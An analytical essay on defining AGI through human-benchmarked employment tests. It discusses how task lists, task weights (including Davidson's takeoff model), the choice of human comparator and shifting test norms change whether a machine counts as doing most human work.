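*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of new work. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which its clerks use to code people's answers about their work, to find the titles each edition added. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that had appeared since 1940. The new titles were mostly in middle-paid production and clerical work until 1980, and since then have been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

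At a constant rate, 60% over 78 years is about 1.2% of employment a year. A ten-year-old baseline would then miss about 11% of current employment, and a twenty-year-old one about 21%. These estimates are rough, because the rate has surely varied and job titles are a poor measure of how work changes. A firm may rename its personnel officers without changing their tasks, and the tasks in a job may also change while its title stays the same.

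Job advertisements provide evidence of the hidden changes. In *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2020) analysed the text of advertisements from three large newspapers between 1950 and 2000. They found a shift away from routine work, both clerical and manual, and towards analysis and dealing with people. The shift was larger than earlier research had found, and much of it took place within narrowly defined job titles. Advertisements describe what employers want, which may differ from what workers do, but that difference wouldn't obviously produce a trend over fifty years.

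Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands*, got a similar result from four surveys of West German employees between 1979 and 1999. The surveys recorded the activities employees performed, so she could check whether the work within each occupation had changed. Occupations had become more complex, especially where computers had spread fastest. Changes within occupations accounted for about 36% of the rise in the workforce's education level. Updating an old list for a human-benchmarked definition therefore requires updating the tasks in each occupation as well as the number of workers.

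*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for AI itself. It measured how far AI could take over the tasks of workers in different firms from 2010 to 2023. Demand for labour fell where AI could do more of a job's tasks on average. It held up better where AI could do a few tasks very well and the rest hardly at all, because workers moved their effort to the remaining tasks, as the hypothetical receptionist did. The data end before AI agents could complete long pieces of work.

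O\*NET itself is the best running record of later changes. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release updated 208 occupations with information from workers and experts, and nearly a quarter of them (49) had additions or changes to their emerging tasks. The count doesn't separate tasks that AI created from the rest. A revised list of working conditions, due in a future release, will have 81 items instead of 57, with remote work and electronic monitoring among the additions. That growth partly reflects changes in work and partly a decision to measure things that people had been doing for years.

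AI has also begun to help write the list. O\*NET names machine learning and a combination of AI and human experts among its sources, and its staff used ChatGPT to identify the drone tasks. If a language model leaves out tasks it knows little about, and a judge then uses the list to test a language model, the test will overstate the model's ability. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the risk is a reason to prefer a release from before 2023 if the definition allows a choice.

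### Nilsson's jobs twenty years on

When Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, he gave a sample of 22 jobs, which the Foresight Institute reprints in full. They range from dishwasher and roofer's helper to geographer and marriage counsellor. He took them from America's Job Bank, a national website where employers advertised vacancies. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) puts the full list at more than 1,500 jobs and gives a web address for it.

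The Job Bank had been closed for nine months when he gave that lecture in April 2008. The Department of Labor's *Phase-Out of America's Job Bank (AJB)* (2007) set the closing date at 30 June 2007. *America's Job Bank Gets Laid Off* (2006) reports that the department had concluded the site cost more than it was worth and duplicated what private companies offered. State agencies chose a private service, the JobCentral National Labor Exchange, to replace it, according to DCI Consulting's *DCI Tracks Latest Developments in America's Job Bank Phase-Out*. The department gave the software to 15 states that had asked for it and arranged to share data on employers and job seekers with 35. Its notice contained no plan to keep the list of jobs available.

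The baseline Nilsson pointed to disappeared within two years, and only his sample of 22 is easy to find. A judge could probably rebuild something close to it. The address on his slide contains "ONetJobCodeList", which suggests that the Job Bank used O\*NET's codes, although O\*NET today has only 1,016 titles and the two lists may never have matched exactly. O\*NET's releases of June and December 2005 are still in its archive, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics published employment by detailed occupation for the same year. Together, these would be a reasonable substitute if the judge disclosed the substitution.

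The table follows five of the 22 jobs to the present as examples. Most of the figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with the rounded ones for receptionists, paralegals and home health aides taken from the bureau's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. The latest proofreader figure comes from Wagedex's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers Salary*, which republishes the bureau's data. The 2005 figure for programmers comes from FRED's *Employed full time*, a series based on a household survey, and isn't strictly comparable with the later one.

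| Job on Nilsson's list | SOC code in 2005 | SOC code now | Employment around 2005 | Latest employment |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Proofreader | 43-9081 | 43-9081 | 18,070 | 4,580 (2025) |
| Receptionist | 43-4171 | 43-4171 | about 1.1 million | about 1 million |
| Paralegal | 23-2011 | 23-2011 | about 224,000 | about 370,000 |
| Computer programmer | 15-1021 | 15-1251 | 524,000 (full-time only) | 121,200 (2024) |
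| Home health aide | 31-1011 | 31-1121 | about 624,000 | 4.3 million, with personal care aides (2025) |

**Proofreaders** had the same occupational code in 2023 as in 2005. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* describes a proofreader as someone who reads a transcript or proof to find and mark errors of grammar, typography or composition, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* changes only two verbs in that description. Over the same period, three quarters of the jobs disappeared. Spelling checkers, the decline of print and the transfer of the work to editors may all have contributed, but the employment figures can't be used to separate their effects.

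O\*NET OnLine's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers* still describes people marking errors with "standard printers' marks", the symbols that once told a typesetter what to change. A judge would give the machine a proof with known errors and count how many it finds and how many it invents. The machine would then have to check that every change had been made in the corrected version. If the purpose of the marks was to get the error fixed, a machine that corrects the file directly should pass. The test should also include a braille text, because the definition covers proofreaders of braille.

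**Receptionist.** The work has changed even though the code and the number of jobs have changed little. O\*NET's list covers answering and forwarding calls, greeting visitors, making appointments and keeping records. In 2005 most people made appointments by telephone. Many now use a website, so the calls that receptionists take are increasingly the ones the website couldn't handle. A test that used recordings of today's calls would therefore be harder than Nilsson's. The 2005 test should include plenty of simple bookings, and it should also require the machine to receive visitors at the front desk.

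**Paralegal.** Employment has grown by about two thirds under an unchanged occupational code. Paralegals research the facts and law of a case, draft affidavits and other documents, organise files and get papers to the court. A judge testing the machine would give it the file of a closed case from around 2005 and ask for the research memo and draft documents that the lawyer needed. Paralegals used to carry boxes of paper to the clerk's office, but many courts now require electronic filing. Under the rule about content, electronic filing counts because the purpose was to get the document before the court in time. But a court that accepted only paper in 2005 would have rejected the machine's filing. The definition has to specify whether the machine works in the institutions of the baseline year or in today's, which would make it much easier to test.

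Part of the apparent collapse in computer programming jobs is a matter of classification. The number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007, long before AI could write useful software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* counts 121,200 jobs in 2024 and projects a further fall of 6% by 2034. The current occupational category covers people who write and test code to others' specifications. People who also design the software are classified as software developers, a separate and much larger occupation. The rule that assigns mixed jobs to the more skilled occupation moves people from the first category to the second. Computing was also one of the two areas that changed most in the 2018 revision of the classification.

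A judge should therefore ignore the present headcount and use the 2005 task list, which includes writing, updating and correcting programs, documenting them, and consulting managers and engineers about what a program should do. Writing a new program from a clear specification would cover only part of that job, so a suitable test would give the machine a working business system of the period, with its old languages and poor documentation, and a request from a user who hasn't explained the problem well.

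**Home health aide.** In 2005 home health aides and personal care aides had codes in different major groups. The 2018 revision put them side by side under healthcare support, still with separate codes, but the main employment survey reports them together. Combined, they are now the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs, more than triple the roughly 1.3 million they had in the mid-2000s. The survey doesn't show how much of that growth came from Nilsson's home health aides.

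The tasks have changed less than the statistics. An aide helps patients wash, dress and move from bed to chair, gives them their medicines, prepares meals and records changes in their condition. A judge could test the record-keeping on a screen. Most of the other tasks require a machine that can work in a stranger's home and lift a frail person without hurting them, and testing it on a dummy in a laboratory would not be enough.

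The two kinds of baseline may also diverge widely for this occupation. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the government expects the economy to add 847,300 of these jobs between 2025 and 2035. That is about one in seven of all the jobs it expects to add. A moving baseline would include all of them, while Nilsson's would still include only the aide jobs of 2005. The occupation codes may change too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* summarises the government's consultation on the next SOC, which asked specifically whether to add new occupations for care workers.

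## Weighting the tasks

Even with a complete list of the baseline year's tasks, "most" of the work has no definite meaning until each task has a weight. A simple count of tasks depends on how finely the list's author divided the work. Suppose the list for a dental receptionist has one line for answering the phone and three for her other duties. Machines that can do only the phone work can then do a quarter of her tasks. If the author splits the phone line into bookings, cancellations and messages, the same machines can do half of them. O\*NET's 18,797 task statements have the same problem, since nobody wrote them to be equal in size.

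### Workers, hours and wages

Weighting tasks by workers, hours or wages can give very different answers, even for a small workplace. Suppose the receptionist's practice also employs a cleaner and a dentist, and machines can do the receptionist's phone work and paperwork and all of the cleaning.

| Worker | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Pay per week | Hours machines can do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
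| Receptionist | 40 | $20 | $800 | 26 |
| Cleaner | 20 | $15 | $300 | 20 |
| Dentist | 40 | $100 | $4,000 | 0 |

Machines can do 65% of one job, all of the cleaner's and none of the third. This averages 55% if each worker counts equally. Weighted by hours, the share is 46% (46 of 100 hours), and weighted by wages it is 16% ($820 of $5,100). Machines can therefore do most of the practice's work only when each worker counts equally. Karnofsky's 2016 clause counts full-time jobs, and leaving out the cleaner's part-time job lowers that average to 32.5%.

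Counting workers suits someone who wants to know how many people's jobs are at stake, and censuses provide the numbers. But a headcount can't be divided among the tasks within a job, so those always need a second weight. Hours can weight both jobs and tasks, though few countries record how long workers spend on each task. O\*NET's importance scores are a poor substitute for hours because an important task can take little time. Helping a patient who has stopped breathing may be the most important thing a dental nurse ever does, but it takes up no time in most years.

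Wages combine hours with rates of pay, which makes them the natural way to read "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the formula:

weight of task T = (total earned by everyone while doing T) / (total earned by everyone)

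Each person adds to a task's weight the time they spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay. An hour of insurance forms therefore adds $20 to the weight of paperwork if the receptionist does it and $100 if the dentist does. The dentist's pay is high because dentists treat teeth, but the formula applies the same hourly rate to everything the dentist does at work. This exaggerates the weight of routine tasks that highly paid people do for themselves, many of which AI can already do.

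The *Takeoff speeds report* also has a more exact definition that avoids the problem in principle. If doing 1% more of a task would raise GDP by 0.2%, its weight is 0.2. The two definitions agree if the economy allocates its resources efficiently, since employers would then pay for each task what it adds to output. In practice, licensing rules, bargaining power and national borders also affect pay, so the two can differ. But nobody can observe what an extra 1% of form-filling would do to GDP, so anyone calculating a figure has to use earnings.

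### Farmers and the two halves of Karnofsky's clause

Karnofsky weighted work by jobs and by wages, setting the threshold at a majority of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages". The two measures can differ widely. Agriculture, for example, employs roughly a quarter of the world's workers (slightly more in 2016) but produces only about 4% of world output.

Farming's share of wages is harder to establish, because most of the world's farmers work for themselves or their families and earn no wages in the strict sense. But we can set an upper limit. Open Philanthropy's edition of Davidson's summary puts world GDP at about $100 trillion, with about half going to labour. Farm output is then worth about $4 trillion. Even if all of that went to farm workers and none to landowners, it would be about 8% of the world's labour income.

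The table uses that upper limit and compares two imaginary sets of machines. One can do all farm work and 40% of everything else. The other can do no farm work but 60% of everything else.

| | Share by workers | Share by wages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Farm work | 25% | 8% |
| All other work | 75% | 92% |
| **Machines that can farm** | **55%** | **45%** |
| **Machines that can't farm** | **45%** | **55%** |

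Each set meets one of the clause's two conditions and fails the other, so both qualify only because Karnofsky wrote "and/or" instead of "and".

AI has so far progressed much more in office work than in farm work, so the machines that can't farm are the more realistic case, and the wage condition is likely to be met first. That condition mostly reflects work in rich countries, because an office worker who earns $60,000 a year has the same weight as thirty farm workers who earn $2,000 each. This weighting is reasonable for predicting the effect on world output, which was Karnofsky's aim, but it is a strange way to decide whether a machine can do most of what people do, because most people live in countries where pay is low. A definition should use one weight or specify that meeting the easier of the two conditions is enough.

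### How automation changes the weights

Automation is one of the main reasons weights go out of date. When machines take over a task, the price of the work falls. Customers buy more of it, but usually not enough to make up for the lower price, so they spend less on it in total. They spend the savings on other things, including work that only people can do.

Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied the performing arts in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. The musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives food as an example of work that has lost economic importance in this way, and healthcare and education as examples of work that has gained it.

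The effect depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Suppose firms in a town buy 1,000 pages of typing a week at $10 a page, and a machine cuts the price to $1. If they order 3,000 pages, their spending falls from $10,000 to $3,000. If they order 12,000 pages, it rises to $12,000, and typing becomes a larger part of the economy.

Davidson's model controls this with a parameter called ρ (rho). In models of this type, the share of spending that goes to task i is proportional to

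aᵢ · Xᵢ^ρ

where Xᵢ is how much of the task the economy does and aᵢ is a constant. If ρ is below zero, more of one task is a poor substitute for another, and tasks lose their share as they become abundant. Open Philanthropy's edition gives Davidson's best guess for research and development as −0.5. With that value, if machines do a hundred times as much of one task while everything else stays the same, spending on it falls to a tenth of its former level relative to the other tasks.

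Wages fall further than spending. The $3,000 that firms still spend on typing goes to the machine's owner, so if nobody types for a living any more, weighting tasks by wages gives typing a weight of zero.

The effect on pay in the remaining work is less certain. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, explains that automating the less expert parts of a job can make the expert parts scarcer and more valuable, as long as other people can't easily acquire the expertise. He also describes how London's black-cab drivers, who had memorised the city's streets, saw their expertise lose its value when satellite navigation let anyone find the way. If displaced typists can easily become care assistants, the hourly pay of care assistants may not rise, although care work may still gain weight because more people do it.

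AI could push the weights in either direction. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) think it could make most people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable, or let more people do well-paid work in fields such as medicine and law. They say nobody can predict exactly which occupations will do well, so it is impossible to know in advance which work a moving baseline will weight most heavily.

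### The same machines at 60% and 15%

A simple economy shows how much the weights can matter. In the baseline year, 50% of wages go to clerical work, 30% to care and 20% to technical work. Machines can do all of the clerical work, half of the technical work and no care. The automatable share is therefore

(0.50 × 1) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.5) = 0.60

Employers then adopt the machines. Most clerks lose their jobs, and spending moves to care and to new kinds of work that machines can't do. Some years later, the machines are still the same, but clerical work accounts for only 5% of wages and new work accounts for 20%.

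| Kind of work | Fraction machines can do | Wage share, baseline year | Wage share, later year | Automatable, baseline year | Automatable, later year |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clerical | 1 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Care | 0 | 30% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Technical | ½ | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| New work | 0 | none | 20% | none | 0% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **100%** | **60%** | **15%** |

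As with the receptionist's week, the same machines pass a threshold of one half under the baseline year's task weights but fail it under the later weights.

The new work explains little of the fall in the automatable share. Most of the fall comes from the shift away from clerical work, which would have happened even if no new jobs had been invented. If the new work didn't exist and the other three kinds kept their later proportions, clerical work would have 6.25% of wages, care 68.75% and technical work 25%, and the automatable share would be 18.75%. A definition therefore has to specify which year's weights apply, as well as whether its task list is updated or frozen.

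### What price indices offer

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because what people buy changes along with prices. They have several standard solutions, each with a counterpart in weighting tasks.

A Laspeyres index, named after a German economist of the nineteenth century, takes what people bought in the base year and compares its cost then and now. A Paasche index does the same with what people buy now. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, that is, the square root of their product. For the economy above, the counterparts are:

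- Laspeyres, with baseline weights: A(t, b) = 60%
- Paasche, with current weights: A(t, t) = 15%
- Fisher: √(0.60 × 0.15) = √0.09 = 30%

The Fisher figure is a sensible compromise for prices. Shoppers buy less of whatever has become expensive, so a Laspeyres index tends to overstate the rise in the cost of living and a Paasche index tends to understate it. The true figure usually lies between them.

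The 60% and 15% figures are exact answers to different questions, so there is no true automatable share between them. The Fisher figure of 30% is not the share of work that machines could do in any year. It would also have fallen from 60% to 30% without any change in the machines, so a machine could qualify as AGI and later stop qualifying. If employers adopted every machine at once, the Paasche and Fisher figures would both be zero, even if machines could do everything on the baseline year's list.

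Chain-linking is another way to keep an index up to date. Statisticians measure the change from each year to the next with recent weights, then multiply the yearly changes together. In the example, the machines don't change between the baseline year and the later one, so every yearly change is a factor of one and the chained share stays at 60%. This is attractive because the figure changes only when the machines do.

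When machines improve, a chained figure can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a share. Suppose that in the later year machines learn to do half of the care work. The share rises from 60% to 75% on baseline weights. On the later weights, it rises from 15% to 42.5%, which is 2.83 times as much. The chained figure multiplies the original 60% by 2.83, giving 170%.

Chaining the work that machines can't do avoids this absurdity. That work was 40% of the total in the baseline year. On the later weights, it has just fallen from 85% to 57.5%. Multiplying 40% by 57.5/85 gives 27%, so the chained automatable share is 73%, close to the 75% on baseline weights. But if machines could ever do all of the current work, the remainder would be zero, and it would stay at zero because chaining multiplies it by each later change. The automatable share would then still be 100% even if people invented a whole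 new economy of jobs that machines couldn't do.

The parallel with prices fails in two ways, the first of which concerns new work. When a new product has no price in the base year, statisticians can usually add it at the next link in the chain and follow its price from then on. But no formula can give new work a weight in the baseline year, because nobody earned anything from it then.

An inflation index and a definition of AGI also serve different purposes. The index measures how much prices change, whereas the definition sets a threshold, and "more than half" has to mean the same thing when it is applied as when it was written. Baseline weights keep that meaning fixed. With chained weights, the verdict depends on the wages of every year in between, which nobody knows when the definition is written. The Laspeyres approach is therefore the right one for the verdict, and the Paasche figure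 can be reported next to it as the current figure.

### Davidson's milestones

Davidson's model makes the fullest use of dated weights so far. It forecasts how long AI will take to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that he fixed the weights to one year because the relative importance of tasks changes, and that he chose 2020 for convenience.

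Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is also fairly arbitrary. He thinks AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as driverless vehicles, while at 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber looking at a leak, choosing a repair and deciding how to move the wrench from second to second is doing cognitive work. This definition makes the weights hard to calculate, because the plumber thinks and turns the wrench in the same minute and is paid once for both. The model avoids this problem by leaving out physical labour, a simplification the *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges.

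#### From 20% to $10 trillion

Weighting tasks by wages lets Davidson express his milestones in dollars. If labour receives about half of a world GDP of $100 trillion, 20% of its work is worth about $10 trillion a year and 1% about $0.5 trillion. The companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses the same arithmetic to equate $3 trillion with about 6% of cognitive tasks.

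According to Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, the $10 trillion is somewhat too high in one respect, because many tasks are partly physical. But AI would probably do more of the work than the people it replaced, since it would be cheaper, and it would also speed up investment and technical progress.

The conversion also depends on what happens to the workers who are replaced, whose pay makes up the $10 trillion. If machines did the same work and the workers stayed at home, the economy would produce no more than before. Output grows by something like $10 trillion only if those workers move to other jobs worth about as much. The model assumes that they do so immediately, which Davidson lists among its limitations.

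The conversion also works poorly in reverse. In 2023, Davidson noted that estimates of the size of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and took this as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He allowed that AI might add more to GDP than its sales suggested. The gap could be very large. If AI did work that cost $500 billion in 2020 for a hundredth of that price, it would do 1% of the world's paid work but bring in only $5 billion in sales. Davidson also expects the Baumol effect to shrink the share of GDP that goes to automated tasks. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence of low ability, and it becomes weaker as AI gets cheaper.

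#### Where the weights matter

Using a different year's weights can move the 20% milestone by years, but it doesn't affect the 100% milestone, because machines that can do every task on the list reach 100% under any weights. In the three-part economy above, machines that could do only the clerical work would be well past 20% on the baseline weights but at 5% on the later ones.

Davidson's weights come from 2020, but the amount of work AI has to take over depends on what people are doing at the time. He distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it, which requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, people write a billion emails a day, and to automate that task, AI has to write more than a billion emails of similar quality. If the former email writers then spend their time programming, replacing programmers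 takes more computing power than it would have before.

#### An economy without a fixed set of tasks

Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary concedes that the set of tasks in the economy isn't literally fixed, and that AI itself will help introduce new ones, some of which may be too hard for AI that can do all the cognitive tasks of 2020. The *Takeoff speeds report* accepts that this objection has some merit.

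Davidson responds by treating each new task as a new use of an old one. If people start paying for a service that machines can't provide, the model counts this as growth in an older task that machines also can't do. In the example above, the new work might be counted as care. Care would then account for 75% of wages in the later year, and the automatable share would still be 15%. But somebody has to decide where the new work belongs. If a judge classed it as technical work instead, and assumed that machines could do half of it, as with other technical work, the automatable share would be 25%.

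The reply works fairly well for a forecaster, who needs only a rough idea of how much work AI can't do. It is less useful in a definition, where how new work is classified could decide whether a system counts as AGI. Davidson also says that the computing power required to train AGI should allow for any newly introduced tasks. In effect, he measures his 20% milestone against the work of 2020 and his 100% milestone against the work being done at the time. He likes his reply but worries that a model with fixed tasks may be misleading in other ways. He concludes that the objection makes the percentage of cognitive tasks a less meaningful measure.

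#### Which year, exactly?

Davidson's publications don't always use the same year. The summary and most of the full report use 2020, but a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* uses 2021. The main text of the companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, weights tasks by their value in 2022, but one of its notes uses 2020. The wording of the weight also varies. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical guide to the model, refers to each task's share of output, while the full report refers to earnings.

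None of this matters much for the forecasts. Davidson thinks that training AGI might take anything from ten times to a hundred million times as much effective computing power as training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, so using weights from a year or two earlier or later would make a trivial difference. The choice of year would matter more for a definition that someone has to apply, and 2020 would be a poor choice. Restaurants, hotels and airlines sent many of their staff home in the first year of the pandemic, so weights based on that year's wages would be too low for serving people in person. Statisticians usually avoid using abnormal years as a base for the same reason.

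Other people also tend to leave out the dates and weights when they describe the model. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of "all human jobs (weighted by economic value)". This description omits the year and replaces cognitive tasks with whole jobs, which is a much harder test.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked in *Is there a public tracker depicting at what dates AI has* whether anyone had estimated how much of 2020's cognitive work AI could already do. The reply came from the version of the model programmed by Epoch, an AI research organisation. It put the share at close to zero, rising to 1% around 2029, a date that looks much too late given today's AI agents. These figures are the model's output, and measuring the share would require someone to go through the tasks of 2020 and find out which ones machines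 can do.

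## Specifying the human worker in the comparison

To decide whether a machine can do a task, a judge has to compare its work with a person's, and people change even when the list of tasks stays the same. The official description of a proofreader has hardly changed since 2005, but today's proofreaders may be better or worse at spotting errors than those of 2005, and they have different software and pay. The threshold for AGI can therefore change even if a definition fixes every task. To prevent this, the definition has to specify which person the machine must match, which year's people set the standard, what tools they may use and what they cost.

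### Which person

In their survey, Müller and Bostrom describe a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Taken literally, this sets a low bar for skilled work. A typical human can't fill a tooth, so a machine that couldn't either would meet the standard for that part of dentistry. They presumably meant a typical worker in each profession, such as a typical dentist.

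*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by comparing machines only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in the language. An "Emerging" AGI performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

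Morris and colleagues think that OpenAI's definition best matches the Exceptional level, and that many other definitions fit the Competent level. The Charter says only that AGI must outperform humans, so the Exceptional rating is an interpretation. A reader who took "humans" to mean average workers would put the same definition two levels lower, at Competent. Exceptional's 99th-percentile threshold is also hard to justify in a definition based on paid work, because 99 in 100 of the people paid to do the job would fail it.

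Other researchers choose the person by education. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten domains, each worth 10%, and a machine must score 100% to qualify. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities, based on a century of research into which test scores tend to go together. The table gives the published scores for two OpenAI models, which newer models have since overtaken.

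| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
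| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This comparator is more demanding than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage. Such a system would have a kind of amnesia that would make it hard to train for any job.

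The score isn't meant to predict whether AI can replace workers. It would be a poor guide because receptionists don't need calculus, and dentists need a lot of knowledge that other well-educated adults never acquire.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing machines with a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would give people and machines the same tests of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and report what percentage of the sample a machine outperforms on each. One of their example profiles shows a machine that beats the sample median on all ten.

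Few people would fit this profile, although it may sound like an average person. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. In practice, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If the scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would be only one in eleven. A machine can fall short of this profile and still outperform most people on most of the faculties.

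The choice of person can decide the verdict on a single result. Suppose a machine finds 84 of the 100 errors in a proof and invents none. With some made-up but plausible scores for people, the verdicts would be:

| The machine has to match | Errors that person finds | Verdict |
|---|---:|---|
| The median adult who finished secondary school | 55 | Pass |
| A well-educated adult | 70 | Pass |
| The median working proofreader | 80 | Pass |
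| A proofreader at the 90th percentile | 91 | Fail |
| The best proofreader tested | 98 | Fail |

The median worker in the occupation is the most natural choice for a human-benchmarked definition, since that is roughly whom an employer gets by hiring someone. The best expert is a better comparison for someone worried about AI that could make scientific breakthroughs, because average ability achieves little in that work.

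But the median worker changes as an occupation shrinks. The number of American proofreaders fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2025. If the weakest left, the median proofreader of 2025 would have been at about the 87th percentile in 2005, and the machine in the table might now fail. The best proofreaders may instead have left for better jobs, which would make it easier for the machine to pass. The definition should therefore compare the machine with the median worker of the baseline year.

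### Which year's norms

Publishers of ability tests have had to account for changes in the population for decades. A raw score, such as 41 correct answers, means little until the publisher has given the same questions to a large sample of people, whose results become the test's norms. On an IQ test, the publisher sets the sample's average at 100 and scales the other scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. The publisher of the WAIS-5, the latest version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 in 2023 and early 2024, in proportions that matched the American census.

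Publishers usually repeat the exercise every 10 to 15 years (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). One reason is the Flynn effect, the tendency of each generation to score higher than the last. In the United States, scores rose about 3 points a decade for most of a century. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found a similar average gain of 2.8 points a decade, with smaller gains in recent decades.

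At 3 points a decade, norms that are thirty years old are 9 points too generous. Someone who scores 100 on today's norms would score

100 + (3 × 3) = 109

on the norms of thirty years ago, which is better than about 73% of the people tested then. A machine with the same answers would get the same two scores. It would be exactly average among today's adults and comfortably above average among those of the 1990s. The effect is similar higher up the scale. A machine at the 90th percentile of the older norms would be at only about the 75th today, so if the percentiles in Morris and colleagues' framework referred to IQ, it would drop from Expert to Competent.

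The rate is uncertain. In one of the validation studies for the WAIS-5, 186 people took both the new test and its predecessor, whose norms date from 2007 and 2008. They averaged 101.6 on the old norms and 99.7 on the new ones. Winter and colleagues calculate a gain of only 1.2 points a decade from this, which would lower the 109 to 103.6.

That difference can matter a great deal in death penalty cases, because a diagnosis of intellectual disability protects a prisoner from execution. The standard American guidance for the diagnosis is to subtract 0.3 points from a test score for every year since the publisher collected the norms. Winter and colleagues describe a man on death row who scored 80 in 2024 on norms more than 16 years old. The usual correction lowered his score to 75, which met his state's limit. At the newer rate, his score would have been 78, and he would not have qualified.

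Winter and colleagues also point out that both the test and the people taking it changed. The overall score now comes from seven subtests instead of ten, with less weight on memory and speed, which may explain part of the apparent slowdown.

Norway's armed forces have given young men the same ability test every year since 1954, which makes it the closest thing to a fixed task list. Average scores rose until 1993 and then fell. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, compared brothers and found the same rise and fall within families. This rules out the theory that scores fell because less able parents were having more children, and points to a change in the environment.

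Freezing the test didn't guarantee that it kept measuring the same thing. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise in scores came mostly from figure-pattern puzzles, and the fall mostly from word and arithmetic questions. It attributes both to specific skills and to changes in how the test works, rather than to general ability. According to the review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, other researchers have suggested that young men now rely on digital tools to calculate, and that some of the words in the test have gone out of use. Conscripts who don't know those words aren't necessarily worse with language than earlier conscripts were.

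Abilities change at different rates, so a single correction won't work for a test like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis that uses the same theory of abilities, found yearly changes ranging from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30. Over thirty years, that adds up to anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 9. According to the analysis, many tests also haven't measured quite the same thing throughout, which limits what anyone can conclude from such trends.

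Skills that people use at work have changed unevenly too. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares 27 countries and economies that tested their adults twice, first between 2011 and 2017 and again in 2022–23. Average literacy rose in 2 of them, stayed about the same in 14 and fell in 11. Average numeracy rose in 8 and fell in 7. Literacy fell by 28 points in Lithuania, so a machine that was 10 points below the average Lithuanian adult in the first round would have been 18 points above in the second without improving. In Finland, where literacy rose by 15 points, the same machine would have fallen further behind the average adult.

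The comparison by education also changes over time. Among adults with degrees, literacy fell in 13 of the countries and economies and rose only in Finland. "Well-educated" therefore describes people of different ability in different years, and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't specify a year.

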